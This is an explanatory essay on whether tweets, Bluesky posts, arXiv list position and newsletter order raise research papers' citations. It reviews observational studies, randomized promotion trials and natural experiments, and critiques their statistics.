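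$$E[Y\mid X]=\exp\Big(w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i\Big).$$

Because of the exponential, each trait multiplies the expected number of citations rather than adding to it. The coefficient for posting before acceptance was 0.503, and $\exp(0.503)$ is 1.65, so papers posted before acceptance were expected to receive 65% more citations than late papers with the same measured traits. The 95% interval runs from 41% to 94%. For influential citations, the advantage was 75%.

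Such an advantage could come from two familiar biases rather than from exposure. The first is early-view bias, which arises because a paper that went online sooner has had longer to collect citations. The second is self-selection, since authors may post their better papers early, and established authors may feel more confident about showing unreviewed work. Bagchi and colleagues cite astrophysics research in which these two biases explained nearly all of the citation advantage of papers on arXiv.

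Feldman's team adjusted for the authors' h-index and for how long each paper had been on arXiv. Time on arXiv made no statistically significant difference, which surprised them. This is some evidence against early-view bias, although time on arXiv and posting before acceptance are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate in a model. The team had no measure of affiliation or quality, and they state that their finding is not causal. They invited conferences to settle the question by randomly choosing which willing authors should post early.

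*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* offers some evidence on self-selection. Authors ranked their own submissions to ICML 2023, a major machine-learning conference, and their highest- and lowest-ranked papers reached arXiv at similar times on average. The low-ranked papers were more likely to appear very early or very late, perhaps because other conferences had already rejected them or ICML later did. So these authors don't seem to have posted their favorites first. The result provides little evidence on whether famous authors post earlier than unknown ones.

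Other studies also find that preprints have a citation advantage, but they compare papers with and without a preprint, not early preprints with late ones. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that papers from this Brazilian AI conference averaged 13.2 citations if they were on arXiv and 8.5 if they were not, without adjusting for who wrote them. *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations* (2025) associates preprints with 19% more citations in French research, and also warns that the data are observational.

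Bagchi's estimate of 21.1 extra citations for early posting avoids the overlap problem in the tweet estimate, because the treatment model separates early and late papers much less cleanly than in the tweet analysis. The team also removed the simplest form of early-view bias by starting each paper's five-year citation count when the paper first appeared. But the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 4 to 39 citations, and researchers may still have chosen which papers to post early based on quality.

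The regression also adjusts for whether a paper was tweeted, so its estimate of 21.1 for early posting excludes any citations gained because early posting attracted tweets. The full effect may therefore be larger.

Early posting could explain some of the gap in citations between tweeted and untweeted papers. If it adds 21 citations, and 90% of tweeted papers but only 40% of untweeted ones went online early, early posting alone would create a gap of about 10 citations, even if tweets did nothing. That is close to the standardization estimate for tweets, though far below 44.

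When estimating the effect of tweets, Bagchi's team adjusted for whether a paper was posted early, but not for how early. A paper that went online a week before its conference counts the same as one that went online ten months before. If people tweet more about papers posted longer before the conference, the estimated effect of tweets may still include some of the benefit of early posting.

### Fewer ordinary papers to compare with

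Bagchi's data cover computer science conference papers that all eventually reached arXiv. Authors posted 48.6% of these papers before the conference in 2013 and 90.1% in 2022. Submissions to arXiv cluster around the conference's submission deadline and the deadline for the final version.

Tweets also became more common, and 78% of the papers from 2022 had at least one. This is hard to reconcile with the 82% in the analysis of papers from 2017 or earlier, since the researchers describe a steep increase in the years between. Counting the 1,620 papers without Altmetric data as untweeted would lower the 82% only to 75%. The two figures may come from different sets of papers or different ways of counting tweets.

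A researcher who wants to compare tweeted papers with untweeted ones has few ordinary papers to use as controls. When nine papers in ten go online before the conference, the tenth may be late for a reason that also affects its citations, such as a company's secrecy or authors who care little about publicity. A paper that no person or bot tweets about may also have gone untweeted for such a reason.

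The 2022 share may no longer hold, as many researchers have since moved to Bluesky. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025) reports that discussion of research on X has also become harder to track since Elon Musk bought the company. A paper with no recorded tweets today may have had plenty of attention on Bluesky, or on X without Altmetric detecting it. Using such papers as controls would make the effect of a post look smaller than it is.

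## Randomized trials of tweeting and other promotion

The computer science regressions ran short of comparable untweeted papers. Researchers can avoid that problem by choosing at random which papers get a post. Strong papers, famous authors and useful code then turn up about equally often in both groups, whether or not anyone has measured them. In the earlier notation, random assignment ensures that, apart from chance,

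$$E[Y(0)\mid A=1]=E[Y(0)\mid A=0].$$

Random assignment makes the selection effect zero on average, so the citation gap between the promoted and unpromoted groups estimates the visibility effect. Chance can still produce a sizable gap, because one heavily cited paper can raise a group's average. Trials therefore need many papers, and most have had too few.

No published trial appears to have randomly promoted machine-learning papers and counted their citations. Most existing trials come from medicine and the life sciences. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) asked AI agents which economics papers they would read in full, and showed them how many earlier agents had picked each one. When a paper was randomly given a head start of five picks, agents chose it 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the other papers. Visible popularity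 can evidently steer AI readers towards arbitrary papers, but the trial didn't measure citations.

### Eleven scientists and 110 tweets

*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is the trial that most closely resembles promotion by a popular account. In it, 11 life scientists tested the effect of their own tweets. They averaged 15,257 followers at the start and 20,310 at the end. Each chose a journal in their field. Once a month, Branch listed the journal's new research articles, left out any that the journal was already highlighting, and drew five at random. The scientist tweeted about one and avoided tweeting about the other four.

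The experiment had ten rounds, with 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls in total. Using four controls per tweeted paper instead of one reduces the variance of the estimated difference between the two groups by more than a third, with little extra work. The scientists wrote the tweets as they normally would, with a short summary, a picture and a link, and didn't tell their followers about the experiment.

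The tweets clearly attracted readers. In the five journals with daily figures, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day. After that, the ratios varied widely between journals. Three years later, the tweeted papers averaged 24.0 tweets and the controls 11.7.

The difference in citations after three years was much smaller:

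| Database | Tweeted papers | Control papers | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7% | 0.258 |
| Google Scholar | 13.4 | 12.0 | 12% | 0.157 |

The p-values come from a randomization test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Suppose that in one set of five papers, the tweeted paper has 20 citations and the controls have 14, 10, 9 and 7. If the tweet had no effect, each of the five was equally likely to be the most cited, so the chance that the tweeted paper would come top is one in five, giving a p-value of 0.2. If a second set had the same result, the chance of the tweeted paper coming top in both would be one in 25, giving a p-value of 0.04.

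The 110 sets allow too many combinations to list, so Branch's team randomly reassigned the labels within each set 100,000 times. For Google Scholar citations, 15.7% of the reshuffled datasets had a larger gap than the real one.

That test is one-sided because it counts only gaps in favor of tweeting. If the reshuffled gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the results imply 95% intervals of about −15% to 30% for Web of Science and −11% to 34% for Google Scholar. The trial is consistent with both no effect and a 25% gain. It is evidence against an ordinary scientist's tweet having an effect as large as the 71% gap that Weissburg and colleagues found for AK.

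The team also repeated the tests after rescaling citations so that each journal counted equally. The p-values rose to 0.709 for Web of Science and 0.415 for Google Scholar. Because the tests were one-sided, the Web of Science value, well above 0.5, means the tweeted papers did slightly worse than the controls on the rescaled measure. The 7% gain in Web of Science citations must therefore have come mainly from the journals whose citation counts vary most.

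### How many papers a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if there is a real effect of a given size. Branch and colleagues estimated how many papers they would have needed by duplicating their dataset until the same percentage gap became significant. They needed 330 tweeted papers for Google Scholar and 770 for Web of Science. With four controls for each tweeted paper, the larger figure would mean 3,850 papers in total, which explains the "almost 4,000 articles" in Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’* (2024).

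Even a trial of 3,850 papers would be unreliable. If the true effect is 7%, the measured gap will fall below 7% about half the time by chance, so a trial just large enough to detect a measured gap of 7% has a power of about 50%. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test. Branch's figures imply that this would take about 850 tweeted papers (roughly 4,300 papers in total) for the 12% effect and 2,000 (roughly 10,000 in total) for the 7% effect. The actual trial, with 110 tweeted papers, had an 80% chance of detecting a gain in Google Scholar citations only if the gain was about a third or more.

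The result therefore doesn't show that the effect is zero. Branch's team acknowledges the lack of statistical power, but also concludes that the scientific literature seems "resilient to attention gaming on social media". That conclusion is too strong, because the trial could easily have missed a 20% gain.

### From views to citations

Each tweet in the trial averaged 2,973 views and 18 clicks on the link. To see how many citations that might bring, assume that half the clicks come from researchers who could cite the paper. Then assume that either one in 20 or one in 200 of them goes on to cite it when they otherwise wouldn't have. The table applies the same assumptions to a hypothetical post with 100,000 views:

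| Step | Tweet in the trial | Hypothetical large post |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 2,973 (measured) | 100,000 (assumed) |
| Clicks | 18 (measured) | 616 (same click rate) |
| Clicks by potential citers | 9 | 308 |
| Extra citations, if one in 20 cites | 0.5 | 15 |
| Extra citations, if one in 200 cites | 0.05 | 1.5 |

Even at the higher rate, a tweet in the trial would add half a citation, or about 4% of what the controls received in Google Scholar. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 8,000 tweeted papers. The large post would be very valuable at the higher rate, but at the lower rate its effect would also be hard to detect. No trial has measured which rate is more accurate.

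Click counts also leave out anyone who sees a tweet and looks the paper up elsewhere, or who hears of the paper from someone else. The tweeted papers ended up with 12 more tweets than the controls, and only one of those 12 came from the experiment.

Follower counts predict clicks poorly. The most followed account in the trial, with 39,000 to 48,000 followers, averaged 2.3 clicks per tweet, while Branch's account, with a quarter as many followers, averaged 54.2. A large sharing account may get fewer clicks per view because its followers see so many papers. AK shared about five papers a day between 2018 and 2023, whereas each scientist in the trial tweeted one experimental paper a month.

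### Downloads beyond the first day

Trials that measured readership over longer periods have found smaller effects. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024) randomized 177 articles in the journal *Acta Neurochirurgica*. The journal's official account tweeted once about each of 89 articles and did not tweet about the rest. After two years, the tweeted articles averaged 256 PDF downloads and the controls averaged 261. Visits to the articles' web pages were also similar.

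This is consistent with the jump in downloads on the day of Branch's tweets. The neurosurgery articles averaged about 590 visits in their first year. An extra 18 visits would add 3%, which would be almost impossible to detect when individual articles differ by hundreds.

In *To tweet or not to tweet, that is the question*, Maggio, Leroux and Artino (2019) tested tweets about three-year-old articles from the journal *Academic Medicine*. The journal's account, with about 8,000 followers, tweeted 94 articles and left 95 as controls. After 30 days, the tweeted articles averaged 14.7 page views and the controls 9.0, a statistically significant difference. PDF downloads didn't differ significantly.

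The tweets probably did not cause the extra page views. Most of those views came after the first week, when few people would still have been seeing the tweets. The tweeted articles also had a standard deviation of 64 views but a median of only five, so one or a few articles must have had far more views than the rest. A single article with about 600 views could explain these figures. Without it, the tweeted group would average about 8.4 views, slightly below the controls.

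### The disputed thoracic surgery trial

Luc and colleagues reported the largest effect, in a trial of 112 papers from two thoracic surgery journals. A team member tweeted 56 randomly chosen papers over two weeks in June 2018, and 11 colleagues were supposed to retweet them to a combined following of about 53,000. A year later, the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the controls.

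Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, challenged the result in *Intention to Tweet* (2020), objecting that the researchers hadn't named their source of citations or shared their data. Davis could find tweets for only 23 of the 56 papers. He then rebuilt the dataset from a list of the papers that had appeared in an earlier publication, and reported the results on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. About 2.4 years after publication, the tweeted papers averaged 5.5 citations and the controls 4.9 (p = 0.47). The list included 16 editorials and three reviews, although the researchers said they had excluded such articles. Without these, the averages were 5.8 and 5.4.

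Luc and two co-authors replied in the journal that they stood by their data. They called the dataset their intellectual property, said that follow-up was continuing, and argued that citations at 2.4 years couldn't refute a result at one year. A reader commenting on Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, said that the researchers had since listed all 56 tweeted articles, which would answer the complaint about missing tweets. But the reader checked five of the articles and found that only four accounts had retweeted all five.

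An early advantage can shrink, as the authors say, but citations accumulate, so for a lead of 2.4 to fall to 0.6, the controls must have gained 1.8 more citations than the tweeted papers outside that one year. Davis found no advantage for the tweeted papers in any calendar year. Trevor Branch, who led the life-sciences trial, argued in the comments that the two sets of averages couldn't both be correct. His argument isn't conclusive, because Luc's team reported gains from a starting count rather than totals. Still, the original figures are hard to believe without the data behind them.

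The p-value in Davis's reanalysis implies a 95% interval of roughly −21% to 45% for the tweets' effect. This interval excludes a fourfold difference but includes a worthwhile gain, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the tweets had no effect.

### The cardiology trial and overdispersion

Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues randomized 694 articles from European Society of Cardiology journals and promoted half of them on Twitter. After about two and a half years, the promoted articles had 12% more citations (95% interval 8 to 15%). The tweets also came with 24 hours of free access, so any effect on citations may have come partly from readers who would otherwise have met a paywall.

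The narrow interval came from a Poisson model, which ignores overdispersion. The negative binomial model allows for it by adding a term to the variance, where $\mu$ is the mean:

$$\text{Poisson: } \operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mu,\qquad \text{negative binomial: } \operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mu+\alpha\mu^2.$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the more the counts vary. *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) followed the neurosurgery articles for 4.5 years, by which time the controls averaged 16.5 citations. Under a Poisson model, the standard deviation would be about 4, but it was 21.9, which made the variance about 29 times the mean.

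Davis (2022), in *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance*, obtained the cardiology data and reproduced the 12% result with a Poisson model. A negative binomial model gave almost the same estimate, 13%, but with an interval of −5% to 33% (p = 0.17). Three other standard methods also gave non-significant results. The negative binomial interval is more than five times as wide as the Poisson interval, which means the Poisson model treated the 694 articles as if they held as much information as about 20,000.

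Later researchers still cite the original result as significant, including Schmidt and colleagues and Betz, Giordano and colleagues (2023) in *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*. Both teams point to other features that might explain it. Editors had preselected the cardiology articles for their interest to readers, and by late 2023 the journals' account had more than 90,000 followers.

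### Smaller trials and a trial of recommended links

Betz and colleagues ran their own trial, #TweetTheJournal, at a cardiology journal whose account had 416 followers in late 2023. Branch's team summarizes two more, by Tonia and colleagues at a public health journal and by Peres and colleagues at *Cephalalgia*, a headache journal. The largest trial, reported in *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* (Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach, 2021), tested TrendMD instead of tweets. TrendMD is a service that shows links to recommended articles on journals' websites.

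| Trial | Papers | Promotion | Follow-up | Citations, promoted against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonia and colleagues | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 2 years | 4.11 against 3.65 (p = 0.70) |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 177 | One tweet by the journal | 4.5 years | 12.76 against 16.47 (p = 0.168) |
| Betz and colleagues | 162 | Four tweets by the journal | About 1 year | 26% fewer (p = 0.105) |
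| Peres and colleagues | 48 | Press releases, graphics, videos, and posts on many sites | 2 years | 11% more in Web of Science (p = 0.18), 17% in Dimensions and 19% in Crossref (both p = 0.04) |
| Kudlow and colleagues | 3,200 | Paid links for 6 months | 3 years | 48.05 against 37.53 (p = 0.001) |

Vieli's team overestimated the statistical power of their neurosurgery trial. They wanted to detect a difference of one citation after two years and expected a standard deviation of 2.35, which required 88 articles per group. The actual standard deviations in the two groups were 7.4 and 12.1. With that much variation, they would have needed nearly 1,600 articles per group to detect the same difference.

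In one of the neurosurgery analyses, which used a negative binomial model, the tweeted articles had 31% fewer citations after one year (p = 0.044). This is probably chance, because it's hard to see how one tweet could put off nearly a third of the people who would have cited an article.

The *Cephalalgia* campaign was far more intensive, and its results were just significant in two of the three databases. But with only 24 articles per group, a 17% gap could normally arise easily by chance. If the standard deviation of citations were about equal to the mean, which is typical, the p-value would be above 0.5. A p-value of 0.04 would require unusually uniform citation counts or a test that ignored overdispersion.

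Six of the trials tested tweets, sometimes alongside other posts: the life-sciences, thoracic, cardiology, public health and neurosurgery trials and #TweetTheJournal. A rough average, weighted towards the more precise trials and using Davis's figures for the disputed ones, is 4% more citations (95% interval −7% to 15%). Allowing for real differences between the trials changes this to 1% (−13% to 17%). These figures are only a guide because the trials differ in follow-up and citation database, but they make a large average effect from this kind of tweeting unlikely.

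TrendMD's promotion was much more intensive than a single tweet. Kudlow's team paid $9,600 for 96,000 clicks on links to 1,600 articles, or 60 clicks per article. The promoted articles had 50% more citations than the controls after a year and 28% more after three. Kudlow and Eysenbach created TrendMD, and the third author, Brown, is an employee. Random assignment limits bias, but they still chose how to analyze and present the results.

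Davis reviewed the one-year results in a post on The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), praising the design but arguing that averages exaggerated the benefit. Promoted articles averaged 15.2 citations and controls 10.1, but the medians were 6 and 5. The promoted articles had also started slightly ahead. Kudlow replied that those early differences arose by chance from random assignment and that none was statistically significant. Kudlow also argued that a few outliers couldn't explain the result, because the 75th percentile was 18 citations for promoted articles and 13 for controls.

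Kudlow's second point is good, but the average gain still looks too large. After three years, 60 clicks per article had apparently produced 10.5 extra citations, or one for every six clicks. Few people who click on a recommended link will publish a paper that cites the article, even if some tell others about it. Medical articles also account for almost half the overall gain, and the promoted medical articles started with an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 1.9 for the controls. Without medicine, the gain would be about 6.7 citations, or 22%. TrendMD probably raises citations, but by less than the headline figure.

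The researchers also found that articles with more clicks had a larger citation advantage. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because TrendMD's software chose which promoted articles to show most often, based partly on readers' earlier clicks. Articles with wide appeal would get more clicks and citations anyway.

Kudlow's trial included 400 articles from engineering and computer science journals, which makes it the citation trial closest to machine learning. The promoted articles averaged 45.4 citations and the controls 36.8, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 20. The researchers excluded arXiv, so the result doesn't cover preprints.

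### Tweets about job candidates

A tweet can affect a career without affecting citations. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 519 economists looking for jobs in 2022 and 2023. Each wrote a tweet about their main paper, and the researchers posted the tweets from an account that gathered about 2,000 followers. For a random subset, they asked established economists in the same subfield to repost the tweet with a comment.

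*Can a tweet become a job offer?* (Hindi, 2026) found that the reposts brought more than five times as many views. Candidates in the promoted group also received about one more campus visit invitation than the others, who averaged 5.4. Women in the promoted group received 0.9 more job offers than the other women, who averaged three. There was no significant effect on early interviews, which makes the extra invitations slightly puzzling, since interviews normally come first.

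The economists who reposted the tweets had a median of 13,450 followers, about as many as the life scientists in Branch's trial. Their reposts may have had a clearer effect because a hiring committee only has to notice a candidate once, whereas a tweet adds ten citations only if it influences what researchers cite in ten later papers.

In the commentary *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, Rousseau (2026) notes that the gains in hiring were larger when a highly cited economist reposted, whereas having many followers mainly increased views and likes. This suggests that readers treat a respected researcher's post as a recommendation. If the same applies to citations, a senior researcher with a modest following could help a paper more than a larger account that posts indiscriminately.

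### What carries over to machine learning

The trials suggest that one tweet from a journal or an individual scientist adds few citations to a typical paper. The same is probably true of most tweets about machine-learning papers, including those from bots. The trials are much weaker evidence about the effect of a post by an account like AK's.

Such an account could have a larger effect because its posts can reach many more people, and researchers probably make up a higher proportion of its audience. Branch and colleagues note that scientists with over 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public as from science, but an account that posts little except machine-learning preprints is less likely to attract the public. A preprint also has more to gain from a post than an article in a small journal does, because specialists may look through every issue of a small journal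 in their field, but nobody can look through everything on arXiv.

Machine-learning preprints are also free to read. Unlike the cardiology tweets, a post about one can't provide free access that readers lacked, but anyone who sees it can open the full paper immediately. Researchers in the field cite new work quickly, so a trial could produce useful results within a year or two.

Accounts that share papers also choose which ones to share, whereas most of the trials promoted papers picked at random. Vieli and colleagues suggest that promoting selected, highly interesting articles may work better. Their evidence is an earlier comparison in which promoted articles were read more, but editors had picked those articles, so the difference may just reflect good choices. The cardiology trial randomized articles that editors had already selected, but its corrected estimate of 13% was still too imprecise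 to show whether promoting selected articles works better.

Someone who runs a sharing account could test its effect by listing the papers they want to share and posting a random half of them. If citations are as spread out as in the earlier calculations, detecting a 50% gain with 80% power would take about 370 papers. Detecting a 20% gain would take about 1,800, roughly the number AK shared per year on average. The hardest part would be keeping other large accounts from posting the unshared half.

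## Visibility that changes by accident: listing order, feed position and outside events

A natural experiment relies on an event that changes how many people see a paper but is unrelated to the paper's merit. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) describe an early example in which journal articles that a newspaper covered later got more citations. During a distribution strike, the newspaper prepared stories that never reached its readers, and the articles in those stories did not get extra citations. Journalists had picked both sets of articles, so their choices can't easily explain the difference.

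Without random assignment, researchers have to use what they know about the accident to argue that the two groups of papers are alike. They also have to argue that the accident affected citations only by changing who saw the papers.

### First place on arXiv's daily lists

Each weekday, arXiv announces new papers in a list for each subject. In the early 2000s, papers that arrived by 16:00 US Eastern time appeared at 20:00 that evening, and later ones went into the next day's list. Each list was roughly in order of arrival, so a paper submitted just after 16:00 was at or near the top of the next one. Each entry included a full abstract, and only the first two entries fitted on a typical screen. A day later, the site no longer showed a paper's position in the list.

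Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers near the top of arXiv's daily listings got significantly more citations than those further down. Authors might have been timing their best papers to appear at the top, or papers there might have attracted more readers. Dietrich (2008) used submission times to separate the two explanations and found evidence for both. Haque and Ginsparg then repeated the analysis with medians, because the averages in the first study had left out at least three-quarters of the papers. They also added two particle physics lists, one for theory and one for phenomenology, which is closer to experiments.

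Haque and Ginsparg's astrophysics data covered 23,165 papers from 2002 to 2004, with citations counted in August 2008. Some authors were clearly competing for the top of the list, since the ten minutes after the deadline brought five times as many submissions as any ten-minute period outside the half hour after it. Haque and Ginsparg treated papers from those ten minutes as deliberate and papers submitted more than 30 minutes after the deadline as accidental, and dropped the 643 papers in between. An accidental paper could reach first place if nobody had submitted right after the deadline, or if an administrator had removed an earlier paper from the list. For particle physics, they used a single cut-off of 20 minutes.

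The percentages below compare first-placed papers with papers well down the same list:

| | Astrophysics | Particle theory | Particle phenomenology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median citations, papers lower down | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Extra citations, all first-placed papers | 83% | 50% | 100% |
| Extra citations, accidental ones only | 44% | 38% | 71% |
| Extra early downloads, all first-placed papers | 82% | 61% | 58% |
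| Extra early downloads, accidental ones only | 53% | 44% | 46% |
| Share of first-placed papers that were deliberate | 66% | 31% | 36% |

"Early" downloads are those from the first 10 to 25 days, depending on the subject, when most of the reading happened.

One day at the top of a list thus seems to have raised a typical paper's citations by more than a third, years later. That is far more than the average effect of the randomized tweets, but much of a research community read these lists every day, whereas a scientist's tweet drew 18 clicks on average.

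### Splitting the gap between selection and visibility

If papers that were listed first by accident show the effect of position alone, visibility accounts for 53% of the first-place advantage in astrophysics, 75% in particle theory and 71% in phenomenology. But these shares depend on how many first-placed papers got there deliberately. If few authors try to be listed first, the selection effect will be small, however much the position itself helps.

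The deliberate papers on their own are a closer parallel to papers that an account chooses to share. In phenomenology, they had a median of 20 citations when they reached first place, according to Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*. Accidental first-placed papers had 12, and papers lower down had 7. How much of the 13-citation gap was due to visibility depends on how first place works:

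| What first place does | Deliberate papers' citations without it | Visibility effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 citations to any paper | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| Adds 71% to any paper's citations | 11.7 | 8.3 | 4.7 |

Visibility explains 38% of the gap in the first case and 64% in the second. For particle theory, the same calculation gives 43% and 58%. These figures are rough because medians can't be divided exactly this way. Haque and Ginsparg attribute the advantage of top positions mainly to authors promoting their better papers. Their explanation is right if first place adds a fixed number of citations, but not if it multiplies them.

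These proportions can't be applied directly to accounts that share papers. These authors were choosing when to submit their own work, and an account that picks from hundreds of other people's preprints may be more or less selective.

### Were the accidental papers really accidental?

Papers that were listed first by accident weren't submitted at random times. On most days nobody submitted a particle theory paper in the 20 minutes after the deadline, so first place usually went to the next paper submitted. In much of Europe, that meant a paper submitted late at night.

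In Haque and Ginsparg's follow-up, most of the apparent visibility effect in particle theory came from European papers. Those listed first by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 8 for papers in the middle of the list. For North American papers, the medians were 12 and 11. Haque and Ginsparg wondered whether people who habitually work late write more highly cited papers. The phenomenology result is more convincing because the gap was six citations in both regions (12 against 6 in Europe, and 14 against 8 in North America).

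Other evidence also suggests that submission time can reflect a paper's prospects. Among particle theory papers listed last, those submitted in the final 20 minutes before the deadline had a median of 19.5 citations, significantly more than the rest. Visibility can't explain the difference, since all of these papers had the same position. Authors may rush to meet a deadline when they have a result that rivals might publish first.

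The particle physics cut-off may also have counted some deliberate papers as accidental, such as one whose author aimed for the top but took 25 minutes to finish the submission. The astrophysics comparison avoids this by dropping the ambiguous papers, but it has only 147 accidental papers in first place. If citations are as spread out as in the earlier calculations, the 95% interval for the 44% gain runs from under 10% to about 90%. Combining the first three positions gives 930 accidental papers and a smaller but more reliable estimate of the gain, 33%.

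The download figures help check whether the citation gains are plausible. Astrophysics papers lower in the listing had a median of 73 early downloads, so an extra 53% is about 39 downloads. These apparently led to four more citations, or about one for every ten downloads, which is a high rate even among specialists. Early readers may have passed the papers on to others, or the papers that reached the top by accident may have been slightly better to begin with. In phenomenology, first place raised citations by 71% but downloads by only 46%, which is odd if the extra citations came from extra readers.

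A cleaner test would use papers that an administrator had moved, since their authors didn't choose the new position. Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that were due to appear last but ended up in the middle. These papers tended to receive fewer citations, as expected if visibility affects citations, but there were too few of them for a reliable result.

The follow-up also found that papers at the end of the particle physics lists did better than those in the middle. Some readers used a page that showed each day's papers in reverse order, and others may have skimmed the middle and paid attention again near the end. In computer science, about 85% of people who read the lists on the web used the reversed page, so most of them saw the last paper to arrive at the top. A study of machine learning papers from those years would therefore have to look for the effect of top position at the end of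 the original list.

### Working papers in a Monday email

The order of papers in an email from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, was closer to random. Every Monday, the NBER sent more than 23,000 subscribers a list of its new working papers, economists' equivalent of preprints, in order of serial number. A paper got its number once staff had finished checking it, for instance for funding disclosures, and authors couldn't predict how long that would take. The employee who compiled the list had never received a request from an author about placement.

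In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues compared papers within the same week's email. First-placed papers were no more likely than others to have a highly cited author, but they were more likely to have had a long delay before publication, so the researchers adjusted for the delay and the day of submission. First place was associated with 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations.

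The estimated citation gain is about 31%, but this is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1% to 69%. These percentages are converted from a model of the logarithm of citations, which gave a coefficient of 0.269 and a standard error of 0.130. The estimate may also be too low, because about half the subscribers received only papers on topics they had chosen, so a paper that was fifth in the full list could be first in theirs.

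Further down the list, views and downloads fell by about 1% with each place, but citations didn't fall. Feenberg and colleagues suggest that busy readers skim, giving most of their attention to the first few papers. Skimming would explain why the top paper had an advantage and why that advantage was larger in longer lists. It doesn't explain why papers lower down lost readers but not citations, unless those readers would never have cited them.

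In September 2015, the NBER began to randomize the order of papers in its emails for each recipient, according to Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*. This is fairer to authors, but it makes position's effect on total citations harder to study, because every paper now comes first in roughly the same number of emails. Researchers can still measure how position affects clicks. To measure its effect on citations, they would need to know which subscribers saw a paper listed first and whether those people later cited it.

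### Clashing talks and a pandemic

*Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) followed individual readers using data from Confer, an app in which people at 25 computer science conferences marked the papers they liked and received a schedule of the talks. Sometimes two papers that a person liked were scheduled for the same time, which made that person less likely to see one of the talks for reasons unrelated to its quality or their interest in it.

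Attending a talk made people more likely to cite the work, even though they could easily have found it online, and they also picked up ideas from other talks in the same session. Teplitskiy called attendance "really, really effective" (*Teplitskiy*, 2023, a University of Michigan School of Information news item). This is the natural experiment closest to machine learning, but listening to a talk takes far more attention than scrolling past a post, so a post presumably affects any one reader much less.

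A pandemic is a less precise source of accidental visibility. Lessmann and Önder (2023), in *Do Twitter's Science Stars Get a Citation Premium?*, reasoned that COVID-19 suddenly increased demand for experts, and that scientists who were already famous on Twitter would benefit most. They compared 13 scientists from the journal *Science*'s 2014 list of Twitter's science stars with 20 of their coauthors, using 1,304 older articles in fields they considered related to COVID. They used difference-in-differences to test whether the citation gap between the two groups widened when the pandemic arrived.

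Lessmann and Önder report that being a star added about 1.07 citations per article per year, or 70% of the earlier gap of 1.5 citations. They seem to have misread their own model, which used the logarithm of citations. The coefficient was 0.0711, and $\exp(0.0711)$ is 1.07, so the stars' articles gained about 7% in citations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 15%. The 70% figure doesn't hold either, because it came from dividing 1.07 by 1.5.

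Even a 7% gain may not be due to Twitter. Compared with 2018, the stars' advantage grew by about 7% in 2020, 1% in 2021 and 9% in 2022, but none of these changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. It's also strange that the effect almost vanished in 2021, when the pandemic was still going on. The stars include the neuroscientist David Eagleman and the autism researcher Simon Baron-Cohen, who are best known for work far from virology. If some stars' articles were more useful in a pandemic than their coauthors' articles, the gap would have widened even if their followers had no effect. The study also concerns a scientist's general fame, which is very different from one post about one paper.

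### Position in a Bluesky feed

Paper Skygest, Greenwood and Garg's Bluesky feed, offers more direct evidence about how position affects attention on social media. It selects posts that link to a preprint or journal site or contain at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. The newest posts come first, so a post's position depends largely on when the user happens to open the feed.

Greenwood and Garg counted likes within 30 seconds of a user opening the feed. Users were about four times as likely to like a post in first place as one that never got above fifth. This is a much steeper drop than in the arXiv or NBER lists. The short window probably doesn't explain the difference, because the pattern was the same with longer windows.

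Position in this feed isn't completely accidental, as Greenwood and Garg acknowledge. Someone may open the feed because a friend has just posted about a paper, and then like the post because of the friendship rather than its position. The post would be first because it was new, so the factor of four may overstate the effect of position.

Likes are also a weak guide to citations. A user can like a post without opening the paper, and someone who skips the post may still find the paper later through a search. The arXiv and NBER studies suggest that attention and citations often rise together, but they didn't clearly do so in Branch and colleagues' trial, so we can't convert likes into citations at a fixed rate.

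The Paper Skygest feed may be most valuable for experiments. Researchers who want to change what people see on a social network usually need the company's cooperation or volunteers who will install a browser extension, but anyone can run a feed on Bluesky. When a user opens Paper Skygest, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the researchers' server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky puts no constraints on the list, so the researchers can randomly assign users to different versions of the feed. By November 2025, they were showing a random subset of users a version that included reposts and quoted posts. They also record what each user would have seen under other versions.

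Testing the effect on citations would be harder. The researchers could move randomly chosen papers to the top of everyone's feed and track their citations, but each paper that moves up pushes others down, which makes posts difficult to compare. With about a thousand daily users, the effect on any paper's citation total would also be small. Varying the order between users and checking which papers those users later cite, as in the conference study, might work better.

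### AI systems as readers and citers

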